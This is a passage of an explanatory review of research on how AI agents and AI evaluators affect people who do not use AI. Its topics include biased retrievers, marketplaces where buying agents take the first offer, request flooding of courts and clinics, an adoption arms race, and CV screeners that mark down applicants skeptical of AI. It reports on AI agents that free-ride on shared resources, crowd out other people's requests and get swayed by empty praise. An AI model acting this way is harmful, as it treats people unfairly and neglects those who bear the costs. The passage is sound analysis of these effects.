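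Their other method works on finished retrievers. They compared the vectors of human passages with those of their AI rewrites and found that rewriting tends to shift the vectors in a common direction. Removing that direction from every passage's vector removes part of the advantage. In the two-number example, this would delete the second number, leaving Denise's guide and the rewrite each at (3, 0) with a score of 6.

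Real passages don't all shift the same way, so this correction also removes only part of the bias. Across the 14 datasets, it cut ANCE's average bias from −0.106 to −0.014 but DRAGON's only from −0.099 to −0.067. On the five datasets where Huang and colleagues compared the two corrections, their correction left 51% of the original bias and the perplexity correction left 65%.

An operator could also strengthen the perplexity correction until human text ranked above AI text, though Wang and colleagues say this might make the rankings less accurate. That would go beyond removing the bias. A neutral system would give Denise's guide and an equally useful rewrite the same score, so ranking hers higher would require another criterion, such as which came first.

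## Could the same happen in purchasing and in shared services?

Unassisted people can lose sales and services even if no AI system prefers AI-written prose. In a simulated market, AI buyers mostly accepted the first offer they received, which would favor sellers whose agents reply within seconds. When a service can handle only a fixed number of requests, people whose agents file many can crowd out people who file one. Courts, a research funder and a software project have already seen surges in requests that may be due to AI, though the figures don't show how much unassisted people have lost.

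### The first offer usually wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents did both the buying and the selling. Each buying agent acted for an invented customer who wanted, for example, certain dishes from a restaurant with outdoor seating, or a job done by a contractor. The agent searched a directory, messaged businesses, received offers and paid for one. It was told to meet every requirement at the lowest price.

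The agents rarely compared offers. The first offer won 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and the third almost never won. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave an advantage of 10 to 30 times. The bias was mildest when GPT-4.1 hired a contractor, but the first offer still won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

Position in the search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses appeared in the directory, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of them about equally often. A likely reason for the difference is that the models see search results together but receive the first offer before they have anything to compare it with.

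Suppose a café's agent asks ten bookkeepers for a quote at two o'clock. Nine have agents that answer at once. The tenth, Denise, is with a client and answers at six, with the lowest price. By then the café's agent may have hired someone else, for reasons unrelated to how her quote was written.

This is an extrapolation, because the simulated market had no human sellers. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may wait longer before accepting an offer. A developer could fix the problem by making the agent wait until a deadline and then compare every offer.

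### Position, brand and wording

Other experiments tested how agents choose from a list, with no race to respond. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows. They shuffled the products and randomly varied prices, ratings and badges. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its share of purchases about fivefold, from 4.5%. A seller whose product moved to the top row could roughly double its price without selling less to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but could raise it only 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither telling the agents to ignore position nor replacing the web page with a plain data list made much difference, so machine-readable listings don't remove the problem.

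An option's position in a list seems to matter less to more capable models. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among real New York hotels and repeated each choice with the order changed. Five small models picked the first listing 88% to 100% of the time. The others responded to the options themselves, and the more capable ones chose more consistently on price and quality.

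Kireyev also found a bias that would hurt small businesses whether or not they use AI. Of the 23 models that did respond to the options, 11 preferred all five big hotel chains to an otherwise identical independent hotel. The number fell to seven after he controlled for neighborhood.

A product's description also affects how often AI buyers choose it. Allouah and colleagues had an AI seller agent rewrite one product's description after seeing how well its competitors sold. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but the best one added 23.6 points. The study didn't include a human copywriter working from the same sales data, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from AI prose and how much from seeing competitors' sales.

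Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that a single added sentence can change which product an AI agent chooses. In 113,472 trials with seven models, they took two closely matched products, added a line such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one, and raised its price until the agents chose it only half the time. At equal prices, the agents chose the product with the added line at least 95% of the time for six of the cues tested. But the price increase needed to cancel those six cues ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

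An almost unanimous choice between equal products can therefore reflect a preference so weak that a 2% discount would cancel it. The preference for AI-written product descriptions in *AI-AI Bias* may be just as weak, since the experiment doesn't show how much cheaper Denise's desk would have to be to beat an identical one with an AI-written listing.

She could add a persuasive sentence without any AI if she knew what kind worked and was willing to boast. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), agents choosing software tools from a directory gave empty praise, such as "world-class", as much weight as claims they could check. Sometimes the praise drew them to tools that couldn't do the job.

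### When is the advantage fair?

A fast reply is sometimes part of the service. If a pipe has burst, a plumber who answers in seconds is better than one who answers in the evening. Clear data can also be valuable. Bansal and colleagues argue that agents on both sides of a market can easily exchange details that no website lists, such as whether a particular combination of options is available. A seller who gives the buyer's agent those details in a readable form reduces the risk of a wrong order.

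A reasonable test is whether the customer would pay for the difference. The café needs a bookkeeper for the coming year and gains nothing from getting a quote in five seconds instead of four hours. An agent that hires whoever replies first rewards sellers for their software and may cost the café money.

The same test applies to data. A buyer's agent can fairly require a price and a start date, especially if Denise can type them into a short form. If she can supply them only through her own agent, the requirement excludes her for a reason unrelated to her bookkeeping. An agent might also help a seller bargain, so it could matter how good the agent is as well as whether the seller has one.

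### How extra requests crowd people out

In a market, a seller without an agent can still win by offering something better, but a service with fixed capacity may give an unassisted person no such chance. Suppose a clinic has 100 appointments and 120 people want one. If each person files one request and the clinic draws lots, everyone has an 83% chance. If 20 of those people instead have agents that file ten requests each, the clinic receives 300 requests, 200 of them from agents.

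| How the clinic fills its appointments | Chance for each unassisted person | Chance of at least one appointment with an agent | Appointments going to the 20 people with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, one request per person | 83% | 83% | 17 |
| Lottery among all 300 requests | 33% | 98% | 67 |
| First come, first served, with the agents fastest | 0% | Almost 100% | 100 |
| Lottery among all 300 requests, one appointment per person | 80% | Almost 100% | 20 |

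When a clinic assigns appointments by lottery, sending a request faster no longer helps, but sending more requests still does. Limiting each person to one appointment fixes most of the problem, as long as the clinic can tell which requests come from the same person.

That limit doesn't help when time to read requests is scarce. If a complaints office can read 100 letters a week, 200 letters from 20 people will fill two weeks even if the office rejects every one. But those 20 people may each have ten real grievances that they never had time to write up, in which case the agents have exposed an existing shortage.

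### Documented surges

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources linked a surge in demand to AI. Some German social courts, for instance, largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

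In nearly all of these cases, a person used a language model to write the text and handled the rest of the process, rather than leaving it to an autonomous agent. The reports come from many kinds of service, but the collection can't show how common the surges are or prove that AI caused them. Schmitz and colleagues looked only for positive cases, and just 25 of the 84 came with figures over time.

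The US federal courts have much better records. People without lawyers filed about 23,000 suits a year between 2005 and 2022, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). They filed 41,490 in 2025 and another 29,323 by May 2026. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), the study behind those figures, found that such cases rose from a long-term average of 11% of non-prisoner civil filings to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. By mid-2025, these cases also generated 158% more docket entries in their first 180 days than before AI. Each entry, such as a motion or an order, takes court time, and only Congress can add judgeships.

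Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the study can't prove AI caused the increase. Shah and Levy call their work descriptive because everyone gained access to the models at once, which left no comparison group. Their most direct evidence comes from a detector that found AI-generated text in 1% of sampled complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. *The New Pro Se*, which covers about 2.8 million filings, found almost the same rise in people suing without a lawyer. This confirms the trend but doesn't establish what caused it.

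Many of these litigants may have had a case before but no means of presenting it, so they aren't simply pushing ahead of others. Even when they get into court, people without lawyers still very rarely win, Levy told MLex in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. The figures show more work for the courts, but they don't establish that someone who writes a complaint unaided now waits longer.

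Research funding is closer to the clinic example. The NIH (2025), which funds medical research in the US, reported evidence that AI tools had enabled lead researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Expert reviewers have limited time, and one researcher's 40 proposals compete for it with everyone else's.

### Do AI agents hold back when resources are shared?

If agents limited their own demands, services would have less need to limit them. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tested this kind of restraint in games where groups of language-model agents decided how much to take from a shared resource, such as a fishery. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the experiment with several models over a simulated 12 months. Groups of weaker models, including GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, typically took more than 70% of the fish in the first month and ran out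 within one or two months. Groups running GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 lasted the full year.

But more capable models aren't necessarily more restrained. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had models decide how much to contribute to a common fund. Groups of Llama 3.3 70B models gave an average of 18.71 tokens, about the same as the 18.3 people had given in an earlier experiment. But models trained to reason step by step tended to free-ride, keeping their own tokens while benefiting from what others gave.

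None of these games included human partners. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) examined whether a partner's identity affects cooperation, but all the partners were AI agents. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) placed three people in a group with a simple programmed bot labeled either human or AI. It tested how the people behaved and found that the group's conduct predicted their cooperation, but the label did not. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), an AI planner divided a common pool among human players, but the planner was not a language model and did not compete with them for a share.

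These experiments therefore don't show whether a language model would take more from a shared resource if the other users were human. The closest evidence comes from the experiment by Wang, Gu and colleagues in which agents divided points and showed no bias against an all-human group.

An agent that files ten requests to get its user an appointment harms every other patient, though, even if it has no hostility toward them and doesn't know whether they are human. The games also rewarded restraint, because the fish ran out if everyone took too many. A patient's agent has no such incentive if the clinic offers 100 new appointments every week however many requests it receives.

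### Who bears the cost of the response?

In response, NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher since September 2025, and it refuses applications that AI has substantially developed. Few researchers had been averaging more than six, so the cap restrains the heaviest users and barely affects someone who writes one proposal by hand.

Unlike NIH, many public services don't know who their applicants are. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity checks so that services can enforce a limit per person. These checks could also help unassisted applicants by filling in forms automatically, but they could become another barrier for people who struggle with online accounts.

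Fees and blocks are quicker to introduce and easier to get wrong. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments to a public consultation. Schmitz and colleagues found measures that made access harder in 14 of their 84 cases, and they warn that these measures deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. An unassisted person could have to wait behind other people's requests and also pay a fee meant to discourage those requests.

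The open-source project curl instead decided to end its payments for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*. AI-generated reports, most of them worthless, had overwhelmed its maintainers. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that maintainer Daniel Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. Ending the payments reduced the incentive to send junk, but it also meant that people who found real flaws by hand were no longer paid.

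In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue against the alternative of banning agents altogether. They think anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent, and providers should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms and by the least restrictive means. They accept server load as a legitimate concern, since platforms have told them that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times the traffic of a human user. By their standard, a limit on requests per person is better than a ban. The limit would stop one patient's agent from filing ten requests but still let someone who finds the clinic's website unusable have an agent file one.

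## Why might people feel forced to act through an AI intermediary?

People may feel forced to use AI when their rivals' use of it lowers their own chances. Each person then gains by adopting it, but if everyone does, they compete on the same terms as before and also pay for the tool. Data from a freelancing site show part of this pattern. Once AI could easily write tailored applications, tailoring helped applicants less, including those who wrote their own. There is weaker evidence that each applicant who used AI gained from it.

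### An adoption game

Let V be the value of success to an applicant, and let c be the cost of using AI, counting money, time and any dislike of sounding like a machine. Let x be the share of rivals who use it. The applicant's chance of success is p₀ without AI and p₁ with it, and both chances depend on x. Using AI pays if:

V × (p₁ − p₀) > c

Suppose there is one place for every five applicants, a place is worth £1,000 and AI help costs £20. Selection works like a raffle in which each unassisted person holds one ticket and each AI-assisted person holds 1.5. Between two otherwise equal applicants, the assisted one then wins 60% of the time, which is the milder end of the middle assumption for close contests. Because the number of places is fixed, everyone's chance falls as the number of tickets grows:

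p₀ = 0.2 ÷ (1 + 0.5x) and p₁ = 1.5 × p₀

| Rivals who use AI (x) | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Expected value without AI | Expected value with AI, after the £20 | Gain from adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 30% | £200 | £280 | £80 |
| 50% | 16% | 24% | £160 | £220 | £60 |
| 80% | 14.3% | 21.4% | £143 | £194 | £51 |
| 100% | 13.3% | 20% | £133 | £180 | £47 |

If Denise's neighbor is the first applicant to use AI, the expected value of the neighbor's application rises from £200 to £280. The advantage shrinks as others do the same, and once about 73% of applicants use AI, even the users are worse off than when nobody did. When everyone uses it, each applicant is back to a 20% chance, and the £20 cost of the AI reduces the expected value to £180. Yet nobody wants to stop, because anyone who gave up AI alone would fall to £133.

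Game theorists call this kind of trap a prisoner's dilemma. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models competition for junior academic research posts similarly and finds that an arms race is the only stable outcome.

The people who can't adopt AI lose most. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants spend a total of £1,600 on AI. The group as a whole is worse off by that amount because the number of places hasn't changed. Each user is only about £6 worse off than at the start, but each person without AI is £57 worse off, so those 20 people bear about 70% of the total loss.

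Even if every applicant used AI, they might keep competing over which tool to use. In the all-AI experiment by Pagan and colleagues, evaluators still preferred some models' letters to others'.

### When does adoption stop short of everyone?

People stop adopting AI help when the next person's gain no longer covers the cost. If the help costs each applicant £80 instead of £20, it is worth buying only until half the applicants use it. Everyone then has an expected value of £160, which is less than if everyone used the £20 tool. A higher price therefore protects applicants only if it deters nearly everyone. In this example, nobody adopts if the cost is above £100.

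Low stakes discourage AI use just as high costs do. If AI help costs £20 and the place is worth less than £200, nobody buys it. People also differ in how much they would pay to avoid using AI. Someone who would pay more than £67 won't use it even when every rival does, though she is still worse off because they do.

Some people may leave the market instead of adopting an AI intermediary. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers in which participation was about a quarter lower when jobseekers were told that AI would do the matching. If the people who leave are mostly unassisted, employers will see fewer unassisted applicants even without rejecting any.

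The 1.5 tickets may also change as more people adopt AI. There is no reason for a bias built into the evaluator, like the shortlisting advantage in Xu and colleagues' simulation, to fade when everyone uses AI. But a human employer may stop being impressed by polished letters once every letter is polished. That would weaken the pressure on the few people still not using AI, although by then their own good letters might not impress the employer either.

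Applicants also have to guess how evaluators will treat AI text, and they may guess wrong. *Jobseekers writing their CVs for robots rather than humans, study suggests* (Jones, 2026) reports research by the jobs site CV-Library, which found that people were changing their CVs because they believed AI might read them. If enough people believe this, applicants can start competing to write for AI before many employers have installed any screening software.

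### What cheap writing did to applications

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and 2024. Workers on the site bid a price for a job and send a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fit its job post.

Before ChatGPT, a well-tailored proposal was a useful signal to employers. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more closely to the job, and those who put in the effort were also more likely to finish the job successfully. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26.

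By mid-2024 the same improvement was worth only about $15, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job well. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took less time were more tailored. The average number of applications per job had also risen from 29 to 63, though AI may not have caused all of that increase.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated what would happen if written proposals carried no information at all. In that simulated market, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Able workers lost work partly because they tended to charge more and, without a proposal to show their ability, had to compete on price.

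The 19% figure is therefore a model's estimate, not an observed fall in hiring. It usefully isolates the loss of the signal from AI's other effects, but it assumes that the signal vanished completely, whereas employers in 2024 still gave tailored proposals some weight.

### Did using AI pay?

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the same site's AI writing tool from the individual worker's perspective. The site launched the tool without notice in April 2023, and only workers on plans costing at least $8.95 a month could use it. The paper compares workers with and without access across more than five million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs.

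Access to the AI tool made cover letters more tailored and raised the chance that an employer would get in touch by 5.2%, though the second result didn't hold up in all the researchers' checks. The effect on the market was much clearer. After the launch, the link between tailoring and being contacted weakened by 52%, even for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't see who had used it, so a worker who had read the job post carefully and written her own reply got less credit for doing so.

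Employers gave more weight to workers' records on the site instead. This change would help Denise if she had a long list of satisfied clients there, but if she had just joined, she would have neither a record nor a letter that employers trusted.

The total number of hires didn't noticeably change, as one would expect if applicants were competing for a fixed number of jobs. The results support the part of the game in which other people's AI use hurts an unassisted applicant, but only weakly support the part in which each user gains. Adoption was also far from universal. About 65% of workers with access tried the tool at least once, but it produced only 17% of all the letters, although others may have been written with ChatGPT. Because the employers were people, the study doesn't show how strong the pressure to use AI would be if an AI evaluator favored AI prose.

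A smaller experiment in the Netherlands similarly found that AI-assisted cover letters were better on average but didn't improve the writers' chances of getting a job. *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026), a notice on the website of SUFE, a Shanghai university, summarizes the work by economists at Tilburg University. Recruiters from companies including Philips and Rabobank judged letters by jobseekers with and without access to ChatGPT. ChatGPT mainly polished the generic parts, while recruiters cared about personal motivation and clarity.

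### When employers get the AI

Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, tested AI assistance on the employers' side of a hiring market. In mid-2023, an online labor market offered a random group of new employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. About three-quarters accepted, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*. Only employers received the AI, although Pagan and colleagues describe the experiment as giving it to both sides.

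Employers who were offered AI-written drafts of their job posts spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to publish a post, but they made no more hires overall. An earlier version of the study, *More, but Worse* (2024), reported 106,565 extra applications to their posts. Many of the additional posts came from employers who weren't serious about hiring, and the AI drafts were more generic, so jobseekers found it harder to tell which jobs were worth applying for. Wiles and Horton estimate that jobseekers' loss from each post was six times the employer's time savings.

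This randomized experiment is good evidence that AI writing can benefit its users while leaving other people worse off. It doesn't show that employers felt any pressure to accept the drafts. Wiles suggests charging employers between ten cents and a dollar for each AI-written job post, which might deter those with little interest in hiring. A similar charge for applicants would be harder to defend, since it would add to the gate tax.

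### Do AI screeners mark down people who are wary of AI?

A person might also feel pressure to sound enthusiastic about AI. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) took 566 real CVs from 24 kinds of job and had GPT-4o rewrite only the self-introduction in each, in four ways. The trusting version expressed confidence in AI and automation. The skeptical version was professional in tone but stressed checking AI's work and leaving decisions to humans. The neutral version mentioned using AI as a practical tool, and the fourth didn't mention AI.

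Seven models then chose between versions of the same CV, seeing each pair in both orders. The table gives the first version's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of all comparisons. A negative number means the second version won more often.

| Evaluator | Trusting vs. skeptical | Neutral vs. skeptical | No mention vs. skeptical | Trusting vs. neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51 | 46 | 9 | 15 |
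| GPT-4o | 81 | 79 | 13 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 62 | 54 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56 | 81 | 58 | −34 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42 | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 72 | 62 | −2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 53 | 72 | 21 | 16 |

Every model preferred all three alternatives to the skeptical version, but Gemini 3 Flash clearly preferred the neutral version to the trusting one, and three other models were close to indifferent between the two. Every model also preferred the neutral version to the one that didn't mention AI. With GPT-4o, mentioning AI helped even in applications for chef and fitness worker jobs. So if Denise wrote that she checks every figure herself because AI makes mistakes, these evaluators would usually prefer an identical CV without that remark.

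Some of this preference may be reasonable, since experience with AI is a qualification for many jobs, but careful checking is also a qualification, especially for a bookkeeper.

The penalty became much smaller when the CVs belonged to different people. Mao and colleagues paired candidates in the same line of work and gave each the trusting and the skeptical introduction in turn. For six of the seven models, the trusting version's lead fell to between 0.5 and 7 points. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, it was 19 points. A 5-point lead means winning 52.5% of contests and losing 47.5%. Qualifications usually decided the result, so a skeptical remark would mostly hurt people in very close contests.

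Changing the instructions to remove the bias had mixed results. When the researchers told GPT-4o to ignore attitudes toward AI, the trusting version's lead over the skeptical one fell from 81 points to 59, but the lead of the version that didn't mention AI rose from 13 points to 82. Scoring skills, impact and professionalism separately, and leaving attitude to AI out of the total, almost removed the trusting version's lead over the one that didn't mention AI, but the skeptical version was still far behind.

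### Boards of people who trust AI

Mao and colleagues also simulated what might happen if this kind of screening filled a company's leadership with people who trust AI. GPT-4o played five-member boards whose members all had the same attitude toward AI. The boards voted on 77 business proposals, each shown once as AI-written and once as human-written. Some proposals contained a fatal flaw, such as a calculation error or a regulatory breach.

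| Board members' attitude to AI | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| Neutral | 100% | 77.0% |
| No mention of AI | 97.5% | 51.4% |
| Skeptical | 97.5% | 14.9% |

The skeptical boards caught most of the flaws and rejected no more sound proposals than the trusting boards did. The trusting boards approved every flawed proposal to hand executive decisions to AI, compared with 72% of those about ordinary operations. If real boards behaved like this, biased screening could lead to more delegation to AI, and people outside the company would then have to deal with AI more often.

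It is doubtful that people would feel forced to act through an AI intermediary. Both parts of the study are simulations, with no real recruiters or directors. Skeptical board members were instructed to value manual verification, and trusting members were told that human judgment is often slow or biased, so these instructions caused part of the difference in scrutiny. The members of each board also all shared the same attitude, and a bias of a few points between different candidates would not by itself produce such a board.

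### The backlash against AI-written applications

Some employers instead discourage AI use by marking down text that sounds like AI. Suppose that in the adoption game, AI help is worth 1.5 tickets with employers who screen applications with software but only 0.8 with those whose recruiters read every application. Before the £20 cost, the first person to use AI gains £100 with the first kind of employer and loses £40 with the second. Using AI therefore pays only if more than about 43% of employers screen with software. A strong enough backlash could stop the race to adopt AI from starting.

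People who write for themselves don't necessarily benefit. Cawley (2026) reports in *A CV used to be a candidate's account of themselves* that recruiters sometimes mistake real candidates for AI, and that most no longer believe anyone writes their own CV. A recruiter who thinks this won't give candidates credit for writing their own.

Applicants who rewrite their AI-drafted CVs to sound human may only be shifting the competition from using AI to hiding it. Someone who pays for an AI draft now also spends time, perhaps an hour, disguising it. Some of that work may still be worthwhile, since Cui and colleagues found that Freelancer.com workers who spent longer editing their AI drafts were more likely to get an offer.

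Employers could also rely less on writing and test people in person. Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, model early-career researchers who choose between understanding their field deeply and using AI to produce more papers. Recruiters in the model can either accept applicants with fewer papers who pass an interview testing their understanding, or require both a pass and a long list of papers. The model compares these policies in theory and does not show that employers are returning to interviews.

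An interview would help Denise only if she got one and a person conducted it. IT之家's *AI简历泛滥之下，Z世代求职者开始担心自己“看起来像AI”过不了初筛* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports on a survey of more than 1,100 jobseekers in the UK and Ireland by Greenhouse, a hiring platform. The survey found that 81% had sent a CV and been rejected without ever speaking to anyone, and that 42% had been interviewed by an AI in the past year.

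### Good reasons to delegate

Many people use AI because it helps them, and they would use it even if none of their rivals did. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, in which an older kind of writing software raised the chance of being hired by 8%. Employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired, which suggests that the help didn't trick them into choosing worse workers.

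Delegation can also leave other people unharmed. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) describes a simulated car rental market in which language models played the customers, their assistants and the sellers. Half the customers had an assistant that could cancel an unwanted extra before the deadline. After the sellers had adjusted their prices, these customers still saved $8.70 a day. Part of the saving came from getting a car at all, since unassisted customers failed to finish a booking on about one day in six.

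Unassisted customers paid an average of $0.38 more a day, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Huang and Xiao had forecast an extra $3.60 because they expected sellers to raise their basic prices to make up for the lost fees. The sellers did raise them, but they also cut the fees for everyone. In other versions of the market, unassisted customers ended up better or worse off depending on how sellers set fees, so the result may not hold for real companies.

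An experiment with real people was more encouraging. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 participants traded colored chips in groups of three over three games, each with a different kind of AI help. Groups gained significantly more only when they could let an AI trade for them. The AI's offers were better for both sides, and players who traded without it also gained 21.6% more.

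Other people's use of AI made an unassisted person better off here, the reverse of the adoption game. Trades can create new value, but when people apply for the same job, one applicant's gain is another's loss. The participants also didn't seem to feel forced to delegate. Only 19% preferred the AI that traded for them, while 44% preferred one that advised them and left the decision to them.

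## Who can get a capable AI agent, and who cannot?

Most people with an internet connection can now get basic AI help for free, but the plans with the fastest service and the highest usage limits cost hundreds of dollars a month. Richer people and countries also use AI more. A weaker agent can cost its user money. In an experiment where agents traded people's real belongings, people whose agents ran on a smaller model got worse prices, yet rated their deals as just as fair as other participants rated theirs. The data on income is much better than the data on language or disability.

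### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish three ways in which access to agents can be unequal.

Availability is whether someone can use even one agent. Even if a company sells a good agent in Denise's country, she can't use it if it costs too much, works badly in her language or takes expertise she lacks to set up. Access to a chatbot isn't enough, because an agent also needs software that connects the model to tools and accounts. Some people could use an agent but choose not to.

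An agent's quality covers its reasoning, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition, such as how hard it bargains. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tools to matter most. For example, an agent that can't log in to a booking system can only give advice, however well it reasons.

Quantity is how many agents a person can run at once. Denise might have an agent as good as a large accountancy firm's and still find fewer clients because the firm runs a thousand agents. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which several modest agents working together did better than one superior agent. This benefit depends on the agents being different, because near-identical copies soon repeat each other's work.

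### Why a delegate differs from a tool

A word processor speeds up Denise's writing, but she still has to do the writing herself. An agent can work while she is with a client, and ten agents can do ten jobs at once. Sharp and colleagues therefore compare using many agents to directing a workforce. They also expect agents to negotiate and bid against each other, so the outcome depends on whose agent is better as well as on what the people do.

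In the chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues, groups gained more from an AI that traded for them than from one that only advised them. The trading AI was no more capable, but players who received advice often changed or ignored it.

Wealthy people have long paid lawyers, brokers and assistants to act for them. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could offer ordinary users the same kind of help. They consider it an open question whether inequality between agents would be worse than existing inequality.

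Sharp and colleagues expect agents to narrow gaps if capable ones are cheap and widely available, if people can instruct them in ordinary language, and if the companies that control accounts and data let the agents connect. An agent that finds benefits its user is entitled to and fills in the forms would help most where paperwork is the biggest obstacle. Some studies of earlier AI tools also found the largest productivity gains among less experienced workers, but Sharp and colleagues doubt this will hold for agents that do whole tasks with little human input.

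### Project Deal

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 of its employees let AI agents trade their belongings for a week. Each participant had a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without checking back with them.

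Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants didn't know about the difference until afterwards. They exchanged goods based on the 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, that agents had made in one of the all-Opus markets, so nobody actually lost money by having Haiku.

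| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher, not statistically significant |

The average price was $20.05, so people with the weaker model lost about 12% to 13% of the price of a typical deal. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The estimates may exaggerate Opus's skill at haggling, because Opus agents may also have found better trading partners.

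Participants also rated how fair each deal was, using a seven-point scale. A 4 meant that the deal was fair to both sides, and the two ends of the scale meant that it was unfair to one side or the other. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Anthropic warns that people with worse agents might not realize they are losing out. But opposite complaints from buyers and sellers could have canceled out in these averages.

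Another test provides weak evidence that some people did notice. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That difference could easily be due to chance. Participants could also compare their results from all four markets, whereas a real customer would see only one.

The participants were volunteers from one AI company who traded small items with colleagues, and some asked their agents to be nice. Price differences might be larger or smaller between strangers with more at stake. Everyone had an agent, so the experiment doesn't show how an unassisted trader would have done.

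### Other contests between unequal bargainers

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), unassisted business students who had just finished a negotiation course bargained against GPT-5. When they negotiated only over the price of a property, the students got 39.7% of the surplus (the total amount by which a deal beat both sides' alternatives) and GPT-5 got 60.3%.

The students did better in a job negotiation that covered several issues. They got 53.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but they had been coached for that kind of negotiation shortly beforehand. In the property task, the students always sold and GPT-5 always bought, so their roles may explain part of the gap. Denise has never taken such a course, so she might do worse than the students in both tasks.

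*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated negotiations between AI agents over real products, from electronics to houses, and found that sellers lost more than buyers by using a weaker agent. Compared with a negotiation between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more, while sellers with weaker models received an average of 9.5% less.

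The weaker models also made basic mistakes. When buying, a small Qwen model that can run on a laptop exceeded its user's budget about 12% of the time, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. No model overspent when the user could afford the full retail price, so the mistake would mainly affect people with little money.

However, a more capable model doesn't always win the better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 simulated supply negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, the middle group did so 0.6% of the time, and the most capable never did. But Alibaba's top Qwen model was the weakest seller against other companies' best models, keeping only 27% of the surplus. The split depended far more on how patient the researchers told each agent to be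 than on which model it used.

The gap between particular models can still be stable. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Grok 4.20, and both did far better than GPT-4o-mini. The order stayed the same when the researchers removed the other side's natural-language messages, so the stronger models' advantage didn't depend on understanding conversation better.

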